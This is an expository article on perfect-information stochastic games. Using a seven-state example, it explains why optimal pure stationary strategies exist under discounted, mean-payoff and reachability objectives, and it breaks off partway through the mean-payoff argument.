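# Perfect-information stochastic games: why simple optimal strategies exist, and why the decision problem lies in NP and coNP

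## What is a perfect-information stochastic game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A perfect-information stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest between two players, Max and Min, in which chance also plays a part. Max wants a numerical payoff to be high, and Min wants it to be low. A token sits on one of finitely many positions, called states. At some states Max picks the token's next state, at others Min does, and at the rest it is drawn at random. The players never move at the same time, and both always know where the token is and the odds of every draw.

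Uri Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis*, calls backgammon the classical example, and chess is the classical example without dice. A state of backgammon consists of the arrangement of the checkers, the player to move and the roll of the dice. Poker falls outside the model because the players hold hidden cards. The theory mostly concerns games whose states can all be listed, and backgammon and chess have far too many. Dieckelmann (2007), in *The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games*, mentions practical uses in software verification and the design of controllers, where Max can represent a program that must work correctly and Min an environment that may act against it.

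### The model, and a small game

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) models the game as a finite directed graph, a collection of points with arrows between them. The points are the states, and each one belongs to Max, to Min or to chance, in which case it is called a random state. The arrows are the possible moves, and at least one leaves every state, so play never gets stuck. Each arrow leaving a random state has a fixed probability, and the probabilities at each random state add up to 1. Every arrow also has a reward, which Min pays Max whenever the token travels along it. If the reward is negative, Max pays Min.

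The definition allows the probabilities and rewards to be any real numbers, but for questions about computation they are usually rational, because a computer has to read the game as a finite string. Play formally goes on forever, so to model a game that ends, we add a state whose only arrow leads back to itself to keep the token there.

A game with seven states is enough to illustrate most of the theory:

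| State | Who moves | Where the token goes next |
|---|---|---|
| a | Max | r or b, as Max chooses |
| b | Min | s or t, as Min chooses |
| r | chance | target with probability 4/5, losing sink with probability 1/5 |
| s | chance | target with probability 1/4, losing sink with probability 1/4, back to a with probability 1/2 |
| t | chance | target with probability 3/5, losing sink with probability 2/5 |
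| target | nobody | stays |
| losing sink | nobody | stays |

Max tries to bring the token to the target, and Min tries to prevent it. From a, Max can move the token to r, where the next state is chosen at random, or to b, where Min chooses. From b, Min can move it to t, where the next state is also chosen at random, or to s, from which it returns to the start with probability 1/2.

Because of this loop, we can't solve the game by simply working backwards from the final states, as we can in noughts and crosses, where no position ever recurs. Here the value of s depends on the value of a, which may depend on the value of b, which may depend on the value of s again. Play still reaches a final state with probability one whatever the players do, because each visit to s ends the game with probability 1/2. The chance that ten visits to s all lead back to a, for example, is 1/1024. A game that is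 certain to end in this sense is called a stopping game.

Some versions of the model have no random states. Instead, a player chooses an action, which comes with a reward and a probability distribution over next states. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) presents versions with and without random states and treats the choice as a matter of taste and technical convenience. Other versions allow only fair coins at the random states. This restriction loses nothing essential, because fair coins can imitate any rational probability. For example, three coin tosses, which have eight equally likely outcomes, can produce the 4/5 at state r. Four of the outcomes lead to the target, one leads to the losing sink, and the other three restart the tosses. The token then ends on the target with probability exactly 4/5.

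### Three payoffs

The rewards along an infinite play form a sequence R₀, R₁, R₂, … whose sum may be infinite, so we need another way to turn the sequence into one number. Three ways are standard.

The *discounted payoff* is

R₀ + βR₁ + β²R₂ + β³R₃ + …

where the discount factor β is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. Late rewards count for less than early ones, as money does under a positive interest rate. With β = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One can also read β as a probability of survival: if the game breaks off after each step with probability 1 − β, the expected plain sum of the rewards equals the discounted payoff. Some authors, among them Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, multiply the whole sum by 1 − β to keep it in the same range as the single rewards. This changes the scale of the payoff but not the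 players' preferences.

The *mean payoff* is the long-run average reward per step,

lim inf, as n → ∞, of (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ₋₁)/n.

The first million rewards do not affect the payoff. The definition uses the "lim inf", roughly the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, because the average may never settle down. Suppose a player arranges one reward of 0, then two of 1, four of 0, eight of 1, and so on. The running average swings between about 1/3 and about 2/3 forever, so the payoff of this play is 1/3.

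The third payoff ignores the rewards. It is 1 if the token ever visits a chosen target state and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the *probability of reaching the target*. A play that continues forever without reaching the target counts as a success for Min. A perfect-information stochastic game with this payoff is called a simple stochastic game, and the seven-state game above is one. Lu and colleagues point out that a simple stochastic game is also a mean-payoff game: if the target's loop has reward 1 and every other arrow has reward 0, the long-run average is 1 if the token reaches the target and 0 if not.

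With discounting, it also matters how soon a play reaches the target. Suppose each arrow that enters the target from another state has a reward of 1, and every other arrow has a reward of 0. With β = 0.9, the play a, r, target has a discounted payoff of 0.9, while a, b, t, target takes one step longer and has a payoff of 0.81. The two plays are equally good if only the probability of reaching the target counts.

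### Origins and names

The discounted and mean payoffs for these games both date from the 1950s, and simple stochastic games followed in 1992. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the general model, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, consider the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version, both players independently choose an action in every round, and every round has some chance of ending the game, which has the effect of discounting later payoffs. Hansen and Nie say he also considered the perfect-information case, in which only one player has a real choice at each state. In 1957, D. Gillette removed the chance of stopping, in a paper on "stochastic games with zero stop probabilities", and used the long-run average payoff instead. According to Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff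 games*, his argument that good simple strategies exist contained an error, which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman repaired in 1969. Anne Condon, in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), simplified the model to a game with two sinks, one winning for each player, and asked how hard it is to decide which player has the better chance of winning.

Gurvich and Miltersen remark that various research communities rediscovered variants of these games many times, and the games have many names as a result. Gurvich and Miltersen call simple stochastic games "Condon games" and the versions with rewards "Gillette games". Papers on algorithms often use "turn-based stochastic games", or 2-TBSGs for short. The usual name in automata theory and verification is "2½-player games", where chance counts as the half player. Lu and colleagues write "BWR-games", for black, white and random. A BWR-game without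 random states is called a BW-game, a cyclic game or a mean-payoff game. Another name is "competitive Markov decision process".

*Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* uses "switching-control games" as a synonym for turn-based games. Elsewhere the term covers a wider class, in which both players may act at a state but only one of them can influence where the token goes next.

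### Strategies

A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise. In the most general form, the player's choice can be random and can depend on the whole history, which is the sequence of states the token has visited so far. The strategy then gives a probability for each available move after every history that ends at one of the player's own states. In the seven-state game, Max could choose b on the first two visits to a and r from the third visit on. Max could also toss a coin at every visit, with a fixed bias or one that depends on the number of visits so far.

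Once the starting state and both players' strategies are fixed, the probability of any finite stretch of play is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For instance, if Max always chooses b and Min always chooses s, the play a, b, s, a, b, s, target has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, since the players' own moves contribute factors of 1. Zielonka (2018), in *Simple Stochastic Games*, constructs the probabilities of infinite plays from these products, which makes the expected payoff of the two strategies well defined.

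A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state, not on the history. It may use randomness, as in "at a, choose r with probability 1/3". A *pure stationary* strategy uses no randomness and fixes one move for each state its owner controls. Such strategies are also called "positional" or "memoryless deterministic", but usage varies. In the chapter on stochastic games by Bertrand and colleagues, a positional strategy may randomise unless it is also called "pure".

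In the seven-state game, Max has exactly two pure stationary strategies, "always r" and "always b", and Min also has two. In general, the number of pure stationary strategies a player has is the product of the numbers of moves at that player's states, so it is finite. Allowing randomness gives uncountably many strategies, because there is a different one for every probability between 0 and 1. Allowing memory does the same even without randomness, because a strategy can then make a separate two-way choice for each of infinitely many histories, and there are uncountably many infinite sequences of such choices. Pure stationary strategies nevertheless suffice for both players under all three payoffs, though this theorem is not obvious.

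Stationary strategies also simplify the game for the opponent. Suppose Min commits to s at state b. Then b behaves like a random state with a single outcome, and Max faces a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a problem with one decision-maker and chance. A strategy with which Max does as well as possible in this MDP is a *best response* to Min's choice. If Max also commits to a stationary strategy, no decisions remain, and the token follows a *Markov chain*, moving with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. If Min had instead committed to a strategy with memory, Max's problem could have infinitely many states, since each state would have to include the relevant part of the past.

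### Value and optimal play

Imagine that Max has to announce a strategy first and that Min then picks the most damaging reply. Write E(σ, τ) for the expected payoff when Max plays σ and Min plays τ. The strategy σ guarantees Max the lowest number that E(σ, τ) can approach as τ varies, its infimum (inf), and Max looks for the σ that pushes this guarantee as high as possible, towards its supremum (sup). If Min has to announce first, the order is reversed. The two results always satisfy

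sup over σ of inf over τ of E(σ, τ) ≤ inf over τ of sup over σ of E(σ, τ),

because knowing the opponent's plan can only help. If the two sides are equal, the common number is the *value* of the game from that starting state. It is the expected payoff that Max can guarantee, at least approximately, and that Min can hold Max to. Bertrand and colleagues cite a theorem of Maitra and Sudderth that yields equality for a much larger class of payoffs than the three here.

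The words "at least approximately" are needed because there may be no single strategy that attains the supremum. For example, Max might have strategies that guarantee 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, but none that guarantees 0.5. A strategy that guarantees the value itself is *optimal*, and one that is optimal from every starting state is *uniformly optimal*. Optimality concerns only the worst case, so Max might earn more with a different strategy if Min plays badly.

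### What counts as solving the game

"Solving" a game has three meanings in the literature. The narrowest is the *threshold problem*: given a game, a starting state and a rational number c, decide whether the value is at least c. In the seven-state game, for example, one might ask whether the value from b is at least 5/8. The second meaning is to compute the values, and the third is to produce optimal strategies. Condon asks a question of the first kind (does Max win with probability greater than 1/2?), whereas Gurvich and Miltersen use the third meaning.

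A fast method for the threshold problem can be used to approximate the value closely by repeated halving. We first test whether the value is at least 1/2, then test 3/4 if it is and 1/4 if it is not. Ten such tests narrow the value to an interval of width 1/1024. To find it exactly, we also need to know that it is a fraction with a denominator of limited size.

Knowing the value of every state does not immediately give Max an optimal strategy, because always moving to a neighbour with the highest value can fail. Suppose Max owns a state with two moves, one to the target and one to a side state that only leads back. Max can be sure of winning from all three states, so they all have value 1 and the rule allows either move. But if Max always moves to the side state, the game never reaches the target. There are ways to avoid this problem, and Gurvich and Miltersen note that, for the games considered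 here, finding values, comparing them with a number and finding optimal strategies are equivalent tasks up to a polynomial amount of extra work.

Because optimal strategies exist in these games, the value is at least c exactly when Max has a strategy that guarantees c. Bertrand and colleagues treat these conditions as separate questions, since the answers can differ in a game where the value is exactly c but no strategy attains it.

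### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how quickly the computation they require grows with the length of the input. The input to the threshold problem consists of the description of the game, the starting state and the number c, and its length is the number of binary digits needed to write them down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, has 31 digits. The class *P* contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm decides, and is the standard way to formalize "efficiently solvable".

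*NP* is about checking answers. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of information with which a polynomial-time procedure can confirm the answer. Take a couple who want to seat a hundred wedding guests at ten tables of ten so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a table. Finding a seating plan may be very hard. But if someone hands them one that works, they can go through it table by table with the list of quarrels and be certain within minutes that the answer is yes. The seating plan is the certificate. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time". They do not mean "not polynomial", a common misreading.)

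If no plan exists, the couple can't prove it just by failing to find one, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for every impossible guest list. The class *coNP* consists of problems whose "no" answers all have short certificates. Every problem in P belongs to both NP and coNP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer.

Condon proved in 1992 that her version of the threshold problem lies in both NP and coNP. This means that "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs, even though each answer is a claim about what happens against every possible strategy of an opponent. A pure stationary strategy can serve as such a proof because it lists only one action per state, whereas writing down a general strategy could require a table with infinitely many histories.

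## Why do discounted games have optimal strategies without memory or randomness?

In a discounted game, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies. The proof replaces the infinite game with a system of equations, one for each state, and shows that the system has exactly one solution. This solution gives each player a move for every state, and these moves guarantee the value against any opponent.

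### Shapley's operator

Suppose the players stop after a single move, and Min then pays Max a bonus v(y) that depends on the state y where the token has landed. Write R(x, y) for the reward on the arrow from x to y, and p(x, y) for the probability of that arrow if x is a random state. The bonus arrives one step late, so it counts for only βv(y). Starting from x, this one-move game is worth

- the maximum of R(x, y) + βv(y) over all moves from x to y, if x belongs to Max,
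- the minimum of R(x, y) + βv(y) over all moves from x to y, if x belongs to Min,
- the sum of p(x, y) · (R(x, y) + βv(y)) over all arrows from x to y, if x is a random state.

Working this out at every state turns the list of bonuses v into a new list of numbers, Tv. The rule T is *Shapley's operator*. Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* defines it the same way, as playing the game once and adding the evaluation of the new state.

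If v(y) is the value of the whole game from y, the bonus is worth as much as continuing the game, so we expect Tv to equal v. The equations v = Tv are the *optimality equations*. We still have to prove that they have a solution and that the solution gives the values.

In Shapley's own model the players move simultaneously, so the operator takes the value of a matrix game at each state instead of a maximum or minimum. A matrix game is a table of payoffs in which Max picks a row while Min picks a column. An example by the game theorist Raghavan begins with a table that has 3 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second. If Max commits to either row, Min can pick the column with 0 in that row. Max does better to choose the first row with probability 1/4, which gives an average payoff of 3/4 against either column.

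With perfect information, only one player has a choice at each state. At a state of Max, the table has a single column. If Max randomises over the rows, the expected payoff is an average of the numbers in that column, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so Max can do at least as well by picking the best row. At a state of Min, the table has a single row, and Min can do at least as well by picking the smallest entry, so neither player needs to randomise. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, makes the single-column argument for problems with one decision-maker, and Hansen and Nie credit Shapley with observing that pure stationary strategies suffice for two players under perfect information.

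### The equations have exactly one solution

To compare two lists v and w, take the largest difference between them at any single state and call it ‖v − w‖. This is their distance in the *maximum norm*. Shapley's operator shrinks it by at least the factor β:

‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ β‖v − w‖.

The proof here follows Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*. Take a state x that belongs to Max, and suppose that (Tv)(x) is at least (Tw)(x); if not, swap the names of v and w. Let y be the best move from x when the bonuses are v. Max could make the same move when the bonuses are w, so (Tw)(x) is at least R(x, y) + βw(y). Therefore

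(Tv)(x) − (Tw)(x) ≤ [R(x, y) + βv(y)] − [R(x, y) + βw(y)] = β(v(y) − w(y)) ≤ β‖v − w‖.

The rewards cancel, so their size does not matter. At a state of Min, the same calculation works if y is Min's best move under w. At a random state, the difference is β times an average of the numbers v(y) − w(y), none of which exceeds ‖v − w‖.

The optimality equations therefore have at most one solution. If v = Tv and w = Tw, then the distance d between v and w satisfies d ≤ βd, and since β is less than 1, d must be 0.

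A solution exists because applying T repeatedly to any starting list produces lists that converge. Each change is at most β times the previous one. If β = 0.9 and the first change is 1, for example, the changes add up to at most 10, and those remaining after many rounds add up to very little. The lists therefore converge to a limit v\*, which satisfies v\* = Tv\*. This argument is known as Banach's fixed-point theorem.

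### From the solution to optimal strategies

We don't yet know that either player can achieve the values v\*. Suppose Max uses a pure stationary strategy that fixes, for each of Max's states, one move attaining the maximum in the optimality equations for v\*. Min may use any strategy, including one that remembers the whole history and tosses coins.

Let Xₖ be the state after k steps and Rₖ the reward on the next move. After every history that ends at a state x,

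the expected value of Rₖ + βv\*(Xₖ₊₁) is at least v\*(x).

If x belongs to Max, the two are equal, because Max picks a move that attains the maximum. They are also equal if x is a random state, because the optimality equation at x is this average. If x belongs to Min, then v\*(x) is the minimum over Min's moves, so every move gives at least v\*(x), and so does any random mixture of moves.

This inequality shows why memory doesn't help. Its right-hand side depends only on the current state, not on how the token got there. Min can use the history to decide how to mix the moves at x, but every move already gives at least v\*(x), so any mixture of them does too.

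It remains to add up the steps. Multiply the inequality for step k by βᵏ, take the average over all histories, and add the results for the first m steps. Most terms cancel in pairs, leaving

E[R₀ + βR₁ + … + βᵐ⁻¹Rₘ₋₁] ≥ v\*(x₀) − βᵐ E[v\*(Xₘ)],

where x₀ is the starting state and E stands for the expected value. There are only finitely many states, so v\*(Xₘ) stays within fixed bounds, and the factor βᵐ drives the last term to zero as m grows. Max's strategy therefore earns at least v\*(x₀) in expectation.

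If Min always picks a move that attains the minimum, the same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that Max gets at most v\*(x₀), even if Max uses memory or randomness. Max can guarantee v\*(x₀) and Min can prevent Max from getting more, so v\*(x₀) is the value of the game from x₀, and both strategies are optimal.

Shapley's argument is close to this one. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives a version in which the players agree to end the game after a fixed number of steps, with a final bonus taken from v\*. The stationary strategies secure exactly v\* in this shortened game, and the bonus matters less the later it comes.

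The proof relies on the players caring about the expected sum of the rewards. Rewards already received are the same for every continuation, and the future from x after k steps is a copy of the game from x with all payoffs multiplied by βᵏ. Other goals, such as quantiles of the payoff, lack this property. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the best strategy for quantiles can involve reckless gambling after a run of bad luck.

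### Games that are certain to stop

The seven-state game from the previous section has no discounting. Its payoff is the probability of reaching the target, so we set v(target) = 1 and v(losing sink) = 0, drop the rewards and replace β with 1. The states r and t then have the values 4/5 and 3/5, and s has the value 1/4 + a/2, if we write a for the value of state a. The other two equations are

a = max(4/5, b) and b = min(1/4 + a/2, 3/5).

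The second equation makes b at most 3/5, which is less than 4/5, so a = 4/5. Then s = 1/4 + 2/5 = 13/20, which is more than 3/5, so b = 3/5. Max should move from a to r, and Min should move from b to t. If Min moved to s instead, Max would reach the target with probability 13/20 rather than 3/5, because the token might return to a.

The discounted proof does not quite cover the seven-state game. In Shapley's original model, every step ends the game with probability at least some fixed δ > 0, and as Kalogiannis shows, the operator then shrinks distances by the factor 1 − δ. But in the seven-state game, the moves out of a and b never end the game. If one list has 0 at all five states where play continues and another has 1 at all five, the lists still differ by 1 at state a after one application of T, so the distance between them has not shrunk.

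It does shrink after several applications. To prove this for any stopping game, we first need a lower bound on how soon the game ends. We can get one by adapting a construction that Zielonka uses for single-player games. The final states form level 0, and we add further levels one at a time. A random state joins the next level if at least one of its arrows leads to an existing level, and a state of either player joins only if all of its moves lead to existing levels. In the example, r, s and t are on level 1, b is on level 2 and a is on level 3.

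Every state belongs to some level. Otherwise the players could cooperate to keep the token among the leftover states forever, which is impossible in a stopping game. If the game has n non-final states, there are at most n levels above level 0. Let p be the smallest positive probability in the game. From level i, the token reaches a final state within i steps with probability at least pⁱ, whatever the players do. So from any state the game ends within n steps with probability at least q = pⁿ.

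Now compare two lists v and w that agree at the final states. One application of T leaves a gap at a player's state no larger than the biggest gap among its successors, and a gap at a random state no larger than the average gap among its successors. After n applications, the gap at any state is therefore at most ‖v − w‖ times the highest probability with which the players, working together, could keep the game going for n steps. That probability is at most 1 − q, so

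‖Tⁿv − Tⁿw‖ ≤ (1 − q)‖v − w‖,

where Tⁿ means T applied n times. In the example, three applications already halve the distance. Within three steps the token must leave r, s or t, and each of these ends the game with probability at least 1/2.

By Banach's theorem, exactly one list v\* satisfies Tⁿv\* = v\*. The list Tv\* satisfies the same equation, so Tv\* = v\*, which means v\* solves the optimality equations. It is the only solution, because any solution of v = Tv also satisfies v = Tⁿv.

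In the lecture notes *Simple Stochastic Games*, Srivathsan proves uniqueness without the operator. Suppose there are two solutions, and take a state where they differ most. Some move from that state must lead to another state with the same difference, since otherwise the difference could not be so large. Repeating this gives the players a way to move that keeps the token forever among states where the two solutions disagree. This contradicts the fact that the token must eventually reach a final state, where the solutions agree.

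In stopping games, a single application of the operator is a contraction if we divide the difference at each state by the longest expected time the players could make the game last from there, and then take the maximum. In the example, these times are 6 steps for a, 5 for b, 4 for s, and 1 for r and t, and one application shrinks every distance to at most 5/6 of its previous size. Dieckelmann describes a single application as contracting in stopping games, but the two lists above show that this is false in the ordinary maximum norm, which leaves the differences undivided.

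Finally, we have to check that the players can achieve v\*. When Max always picks a maximising move, the expected value of v\*(Xₘ) is at least v\*(x₀) for every m. Since v\* is 1 at the target, 0 at the losing sink and at most 1 elsewhere, this means that

P(target reached within m steps) + P(game still going after m steps) ≥ v\*(x₀).

In a stopping game, the second probability tends to zero, so Max is guaranteed at least v\*(x₀). The argument for Min is symmetric. If play could go on forever, the second probability might not tend to zero, so games without discounting need a further argument unless they are certain to stop.

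### Value iteration

The proof also contains a method of calculation. *Value iteration* starts from any list and applies T until the numbers hardly change. For the seven-state game, starting from 0 at every state except the target, it gives:

| Round | a | b | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
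| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

A fifth round changes nothing, so the values after the fourth are exact. After m rounds, the entry for a state is the value of the game shortened to m moves, which is the probability with which Max can reach the target from that state within m moves.

In these shortened games, the best move can depend on how many moves are left. With three moves left at b, Min should go to s, because even if the token returns to a, Max has no time to go through r to the target. Max then wins with probability only 0.25. With four moves left, Max has enough time, so Min should choose t. Renault's theorem for games with a fixed number of stages therefore provides optimal strategies that depend on both the state and the stage. In the infinite game, the game that remains from a given state is the same at every stage. The equation v\* = Tv\* has the same list on both sides,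 so the players do not need to track the stage.

Value iteration usually approaches the solution without ever reaching it. Hansen and colleagues show that in a discounted game, the error after m rounds is at most βᵐ times the initial error. With β = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the error to a tenth or less, but with β = 0.99 it can take about 230. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) traces the algorithm to Richard Bellman's 1957 work on Markov decision processes, although Shapley had already used the same idea in his proof. Faster algorithms now exist for finding the fixed point of a contraction in the maximum norm, including the one in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026).

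### One strategy for every starting state

We derived the strategies from a single system of equations for all states, and the verification works from any starting state x₀. The strategies are therefore uniformly optimal.

This is stronger than optimality from one starting state. Suppose the seven-state game starts at a, and Min plans to move from b to s. Max's best choice is still to go to r, which wins with probability 4/5, so Min's plan is optimal from a. The mistake matters only when the token is at b, where the plan gives Max a winning probability of 13/20 instead of 3/5. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compares uniform optimality to subgame perfection, the game-theoretic requirement that players also choose well in parts of the game they do not expect to reach.

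A pure stationary strategy in a discounted or stopping game is uniformly optimal exactly when it always chooses a move that attains the maximum or minimum in the optimality equations. We have already seen that such moves suffice. Conversely, if Max chooses a worse move at some state, Min can play optimally from then on and hold Max below the value of that state. When several moves tie for best, a player can safely choose any of them, unlike in the game from the previous section, where Max could move back and forth forever between states of value 1.

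Some papers use the term differently. Avrachenkov, Cottatellucci and Maggi (2010), in *Algorithms for uniform optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum stochastic games*, call a strategy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The previous section's discounted version of the seven-state game, in which only entering the target earns a reward, illustrates the difference. With β = 0.9, the value from a is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. From b, moving to t gives Max 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while moving to s gives 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.9 × 0.72/2) ≈ 0.517. Min prefers s because the detour delays Max's reward. The moves are equally good when β² = 7/8, or β ≈ 0.935, and for every larger β below 1 Min should choose t, as in the game without discounting.

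## Does the result survive when the future is not discounted?

Both players still have uniformly optimal pure stationary strategies when the payoff is the long-run average or the probability of reaching a target. The proof for discounted games no longer works, because it needs β < 1 to show that the optimality equations have only one solution and to make the distant future negligible. The proof for these payoffs takes strategies that are optimal for β very close to 1 and shows that they remain optimal in the limit.

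### What goes wrong at β = 1

With β = 1, Shapley's operator no longer brings lists closer together. If we add 5 to every entry of v, every entry of Tv also grows by 5, so the original and shifted lists are as far apart after applying T as before. The equations v = Tv may have no solution. For example, a single state whose loop has reward 1 gives v = 1 + v, which no number satisfies.

Under the mean payoff, the reward from a single move does not affect the long-run average. The value of a Max state is therefore the largest value among its successors, the value of a Min state is the smallest, and the value of a random state is the average of its successors' values. But the rewards do not appear in these equations, and assigning the same number to every state solves them, whatever the number.

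If the payoff is the probability of reaching a target, we also know that v(target) = 1 and v(losing sink) = 0, but the equations can still have more than one solution. Suppose Max owns two states, x and y. The token can go from x to y or to a fair coin toss between the target and the losing sink, and it can only return from y to x. The equations are x = max(1/2, y) and y = x. Setting both x and y to any number from 1/2 to 1 solves them, although Max cannot win with probability greater than 1/2. If Min owns x and y instead, any number from 0 to 1/2 works. The true value is then 0, because Min can keep the token moving between x and y forever.

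In both cases the smallest solution is the right one, as it is in every simple stochastic game. Value iteration that starts from 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else produces values that rise to the smallest non-negative solution, v\*. Max can guarantee almost v\* by trying to reach the target within a large fixed number of moves. Min can hold Max to v\* by always choosing a move that attains the minimum in the equations. The expected value of v\* at the token's position then never rises above its starting value. Since v\* is 1 at the target and never negative, the probability of reaching the target is at most that starting value.

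Min therefore has an optimal pure stationary strategy. Max's side is harder because always choosing a move of highest value may not be optimal. Suppose we replace the coin toss in the example with the target. Then x and y both have value 1, so Max's two moves at x tie, but if Max always chooses y, the token never reaches the target.

The example also shows that a tiny change in a strategy can have a large effect. If Max chooses the target with any positive probability at each visit to x, even one in a million, the token reaches it with probability one, but if that probability is zero, the token never reaches it. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, mention such jumps and the loss of contraction as reasons why undiscounted games are difficult to compute with. Zielonka warns that an algorithm that improves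 Max's strategy step by step may fail to converge if it replaces a move with another that looks equally good. Here it could replace the target with y, switch back because the new strategy never wins, and repeat this forever.

### Strategies that stay optimal as β approaches 1

Discounting breaks the tie at x. If the target's loop has a reward of 1 and every other arrow has a reward of 0, going straight from x to the target has a discounted payoff of β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β), while detouring once through y first has a payoff of β³/(1 − β). The direct move is better for every β below 1.

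This suggests using a strategy from the discounted game in the undiscounted one. But the best strategy can depend on β. In the seven-state game, Min's best move at b changes from s to t at β ≈ 0.935. We have to show that the best strategies eventually stop changing as β approaches 1.

The statistician David Blackwell did this for one-player games in 1962, and Gaubert and colleagues use the same idea for two players. Fix a pure stationary strategy for each player. The discounted payoffs v(x) then satisfy one linear equation per state,

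v(x) = r(x) + β · (the average of v over the next state),

where r(x) is the expected reward on the next move. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each v(x) as a quotient of two determinants. These determinants are polynomials in β, so v(x) is a *rational function* of β.

In the seven-state game, suppose the reward is 1 on the target's loop and 0 elsewhere. All payoffs below are multiplied by 1 − β. If Max always chooses b and Min always chooses s, the payoff from a is β³/(4 − 2β³). If Max always chooses r, the payoff from b is 3β²/5 when Min chooses t and β²/4 + 2β⁴/5 when Min chooses s. Min's best move changes at β² = 7/8, where these last two payoffs are equal.

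Two different rational functions can agree at only finitely many points. There are finitely many pairs of pure stationary strategies and finitely many starting states, so the payoffs of different pairs cross at only finitely many values of β. Let β₀ be the largest such value below 1, or 0 if there is none. Between β₀ and 1, the ranking of the pairs for each starting state never changes.

For any β between β₀ and 1, let (σ\*, τ\*) be a pair of pure stationary strategies that is optimal for β. Suppose Max could do better against τ\* at some other discount factor β′ between β₀ and 1. With τ\* fixed, Max faces a discounted MDP, so some pure stationary strategy would also do better at β′. But then the ranking would have changed between β and β′, which is impossible. The same argument applies to Min, so (σ\*, τ\*) is optimal for every discount factor between β₀ and 1. A pair that is optimal for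 all discount factors close enough to 1 is *Blackwell optimal*. The *Blackwell threshold* is the smallest number above which every optimal pair of pure stationary strategies is Blackwell optimal. For the seven-state game it is √(7/8) ≈ 0.935.

We still have to connect the discounted payoff with the mean payoff. Let Aₙ be the average of the first n rewards. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

(1 − β)(R₀ + βR₁ + β²R₂ + …) = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …, where wₙ = (1 − β)² n βⁿ⁻¹.

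The weights wₙ are positive and add up to 1. As β approaches 1, each weight tends to 0, so the total weight shifts toward late averages. If the averages converge, the left-hand side therefore converges to the same limit. With two fixed stationary strategies, the token follows a finite Markov chain, and Lu and colleagues use the fact that its average reward converges with probability one. So if we multiply the discounted payoff of a pair of strategies by 1 − β and let β tend to 1, we get the pair's mean payoff. For "always b" against "always s", for example, β³/(4 − 2β³) tends to 1/2, which is Max's probability of winning from a.

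The comparisons between payoffs also hold in the limit, so neither player can improve on (σ\*, τ\*) in the mean-payoff game by switching to another pure stationary strategy.

A strategy can be optimal for the mean payoff without being Blackwell optimal. If Max can move to the target directly or through a state that leads only there, both routes have a mean payoff of 1, but only the direct one is optimal with discounting. Gaubert and colleagues study a scale of criteria between mean-payoff optimality and Blackwell optimality.

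### Opponents with memory, and the gap in Gillette's proof

For every β close to 1, σ\* guarantees Max at least the discounted value, even if Min's strategy depends on the history. Letting β tend to 1 is not enough to prove that σ\* also guarantees Max at least the mean-payoff value against such strategies.

A player with memory may be able to produce rewards whose running average never converges. The sequence in the first section (one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on) has a mean payoff of 1/3. But its discounted payoff multiplied by 1 − β stays within 0.01 of 1/2 as β approaches 1, because the weights wₙ combine the low averages with the high ones. A lower bound on the discounted payoffs therefore need not be a lower bound on the mean payoff.

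By the usual account, the gap in Gillette's 1957 proof is in this passage to the limit, where he used a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood without checking that its conditions held. For bounded rewards, the theorem implies that if the discounted payoff multiplied by 1 − β converges as β tends to 1, then the running average converges to the same number. It does not imply that the two have the same lim inf when neither converges.

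Liggett and Lippman closed the gap in 1969. According to Gurvich and Miltersen, the 1969 proof shows that a pure stationary strategy is optimal for the mean payoff if it is optimal for all β sufficiently close to 1. *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (Loff and Skomra, 2024) also credits Liggett and Lippman with showing that Blackwell-optimal strategies always exist.

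The missing step is a theorem about MDPs. Once Max commits to σ\*, Min faces an MDP, and in an MDP with mean payoff no strategy with memory or randomness does better than the best pure stationary one. We can prove what we need from the way the discounted values grow as β approaches 1. Write vᵦ(x) for the discounted payoff of (σ\*, τ\*) from x, and g(x) for its mean payoff. Then

vᵦ(x) = g(x)/(1 − β) + h(x) + terms that vanish as β tends to 1.

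The number h(x) is a correction for what the players gain or lose before the average settles.

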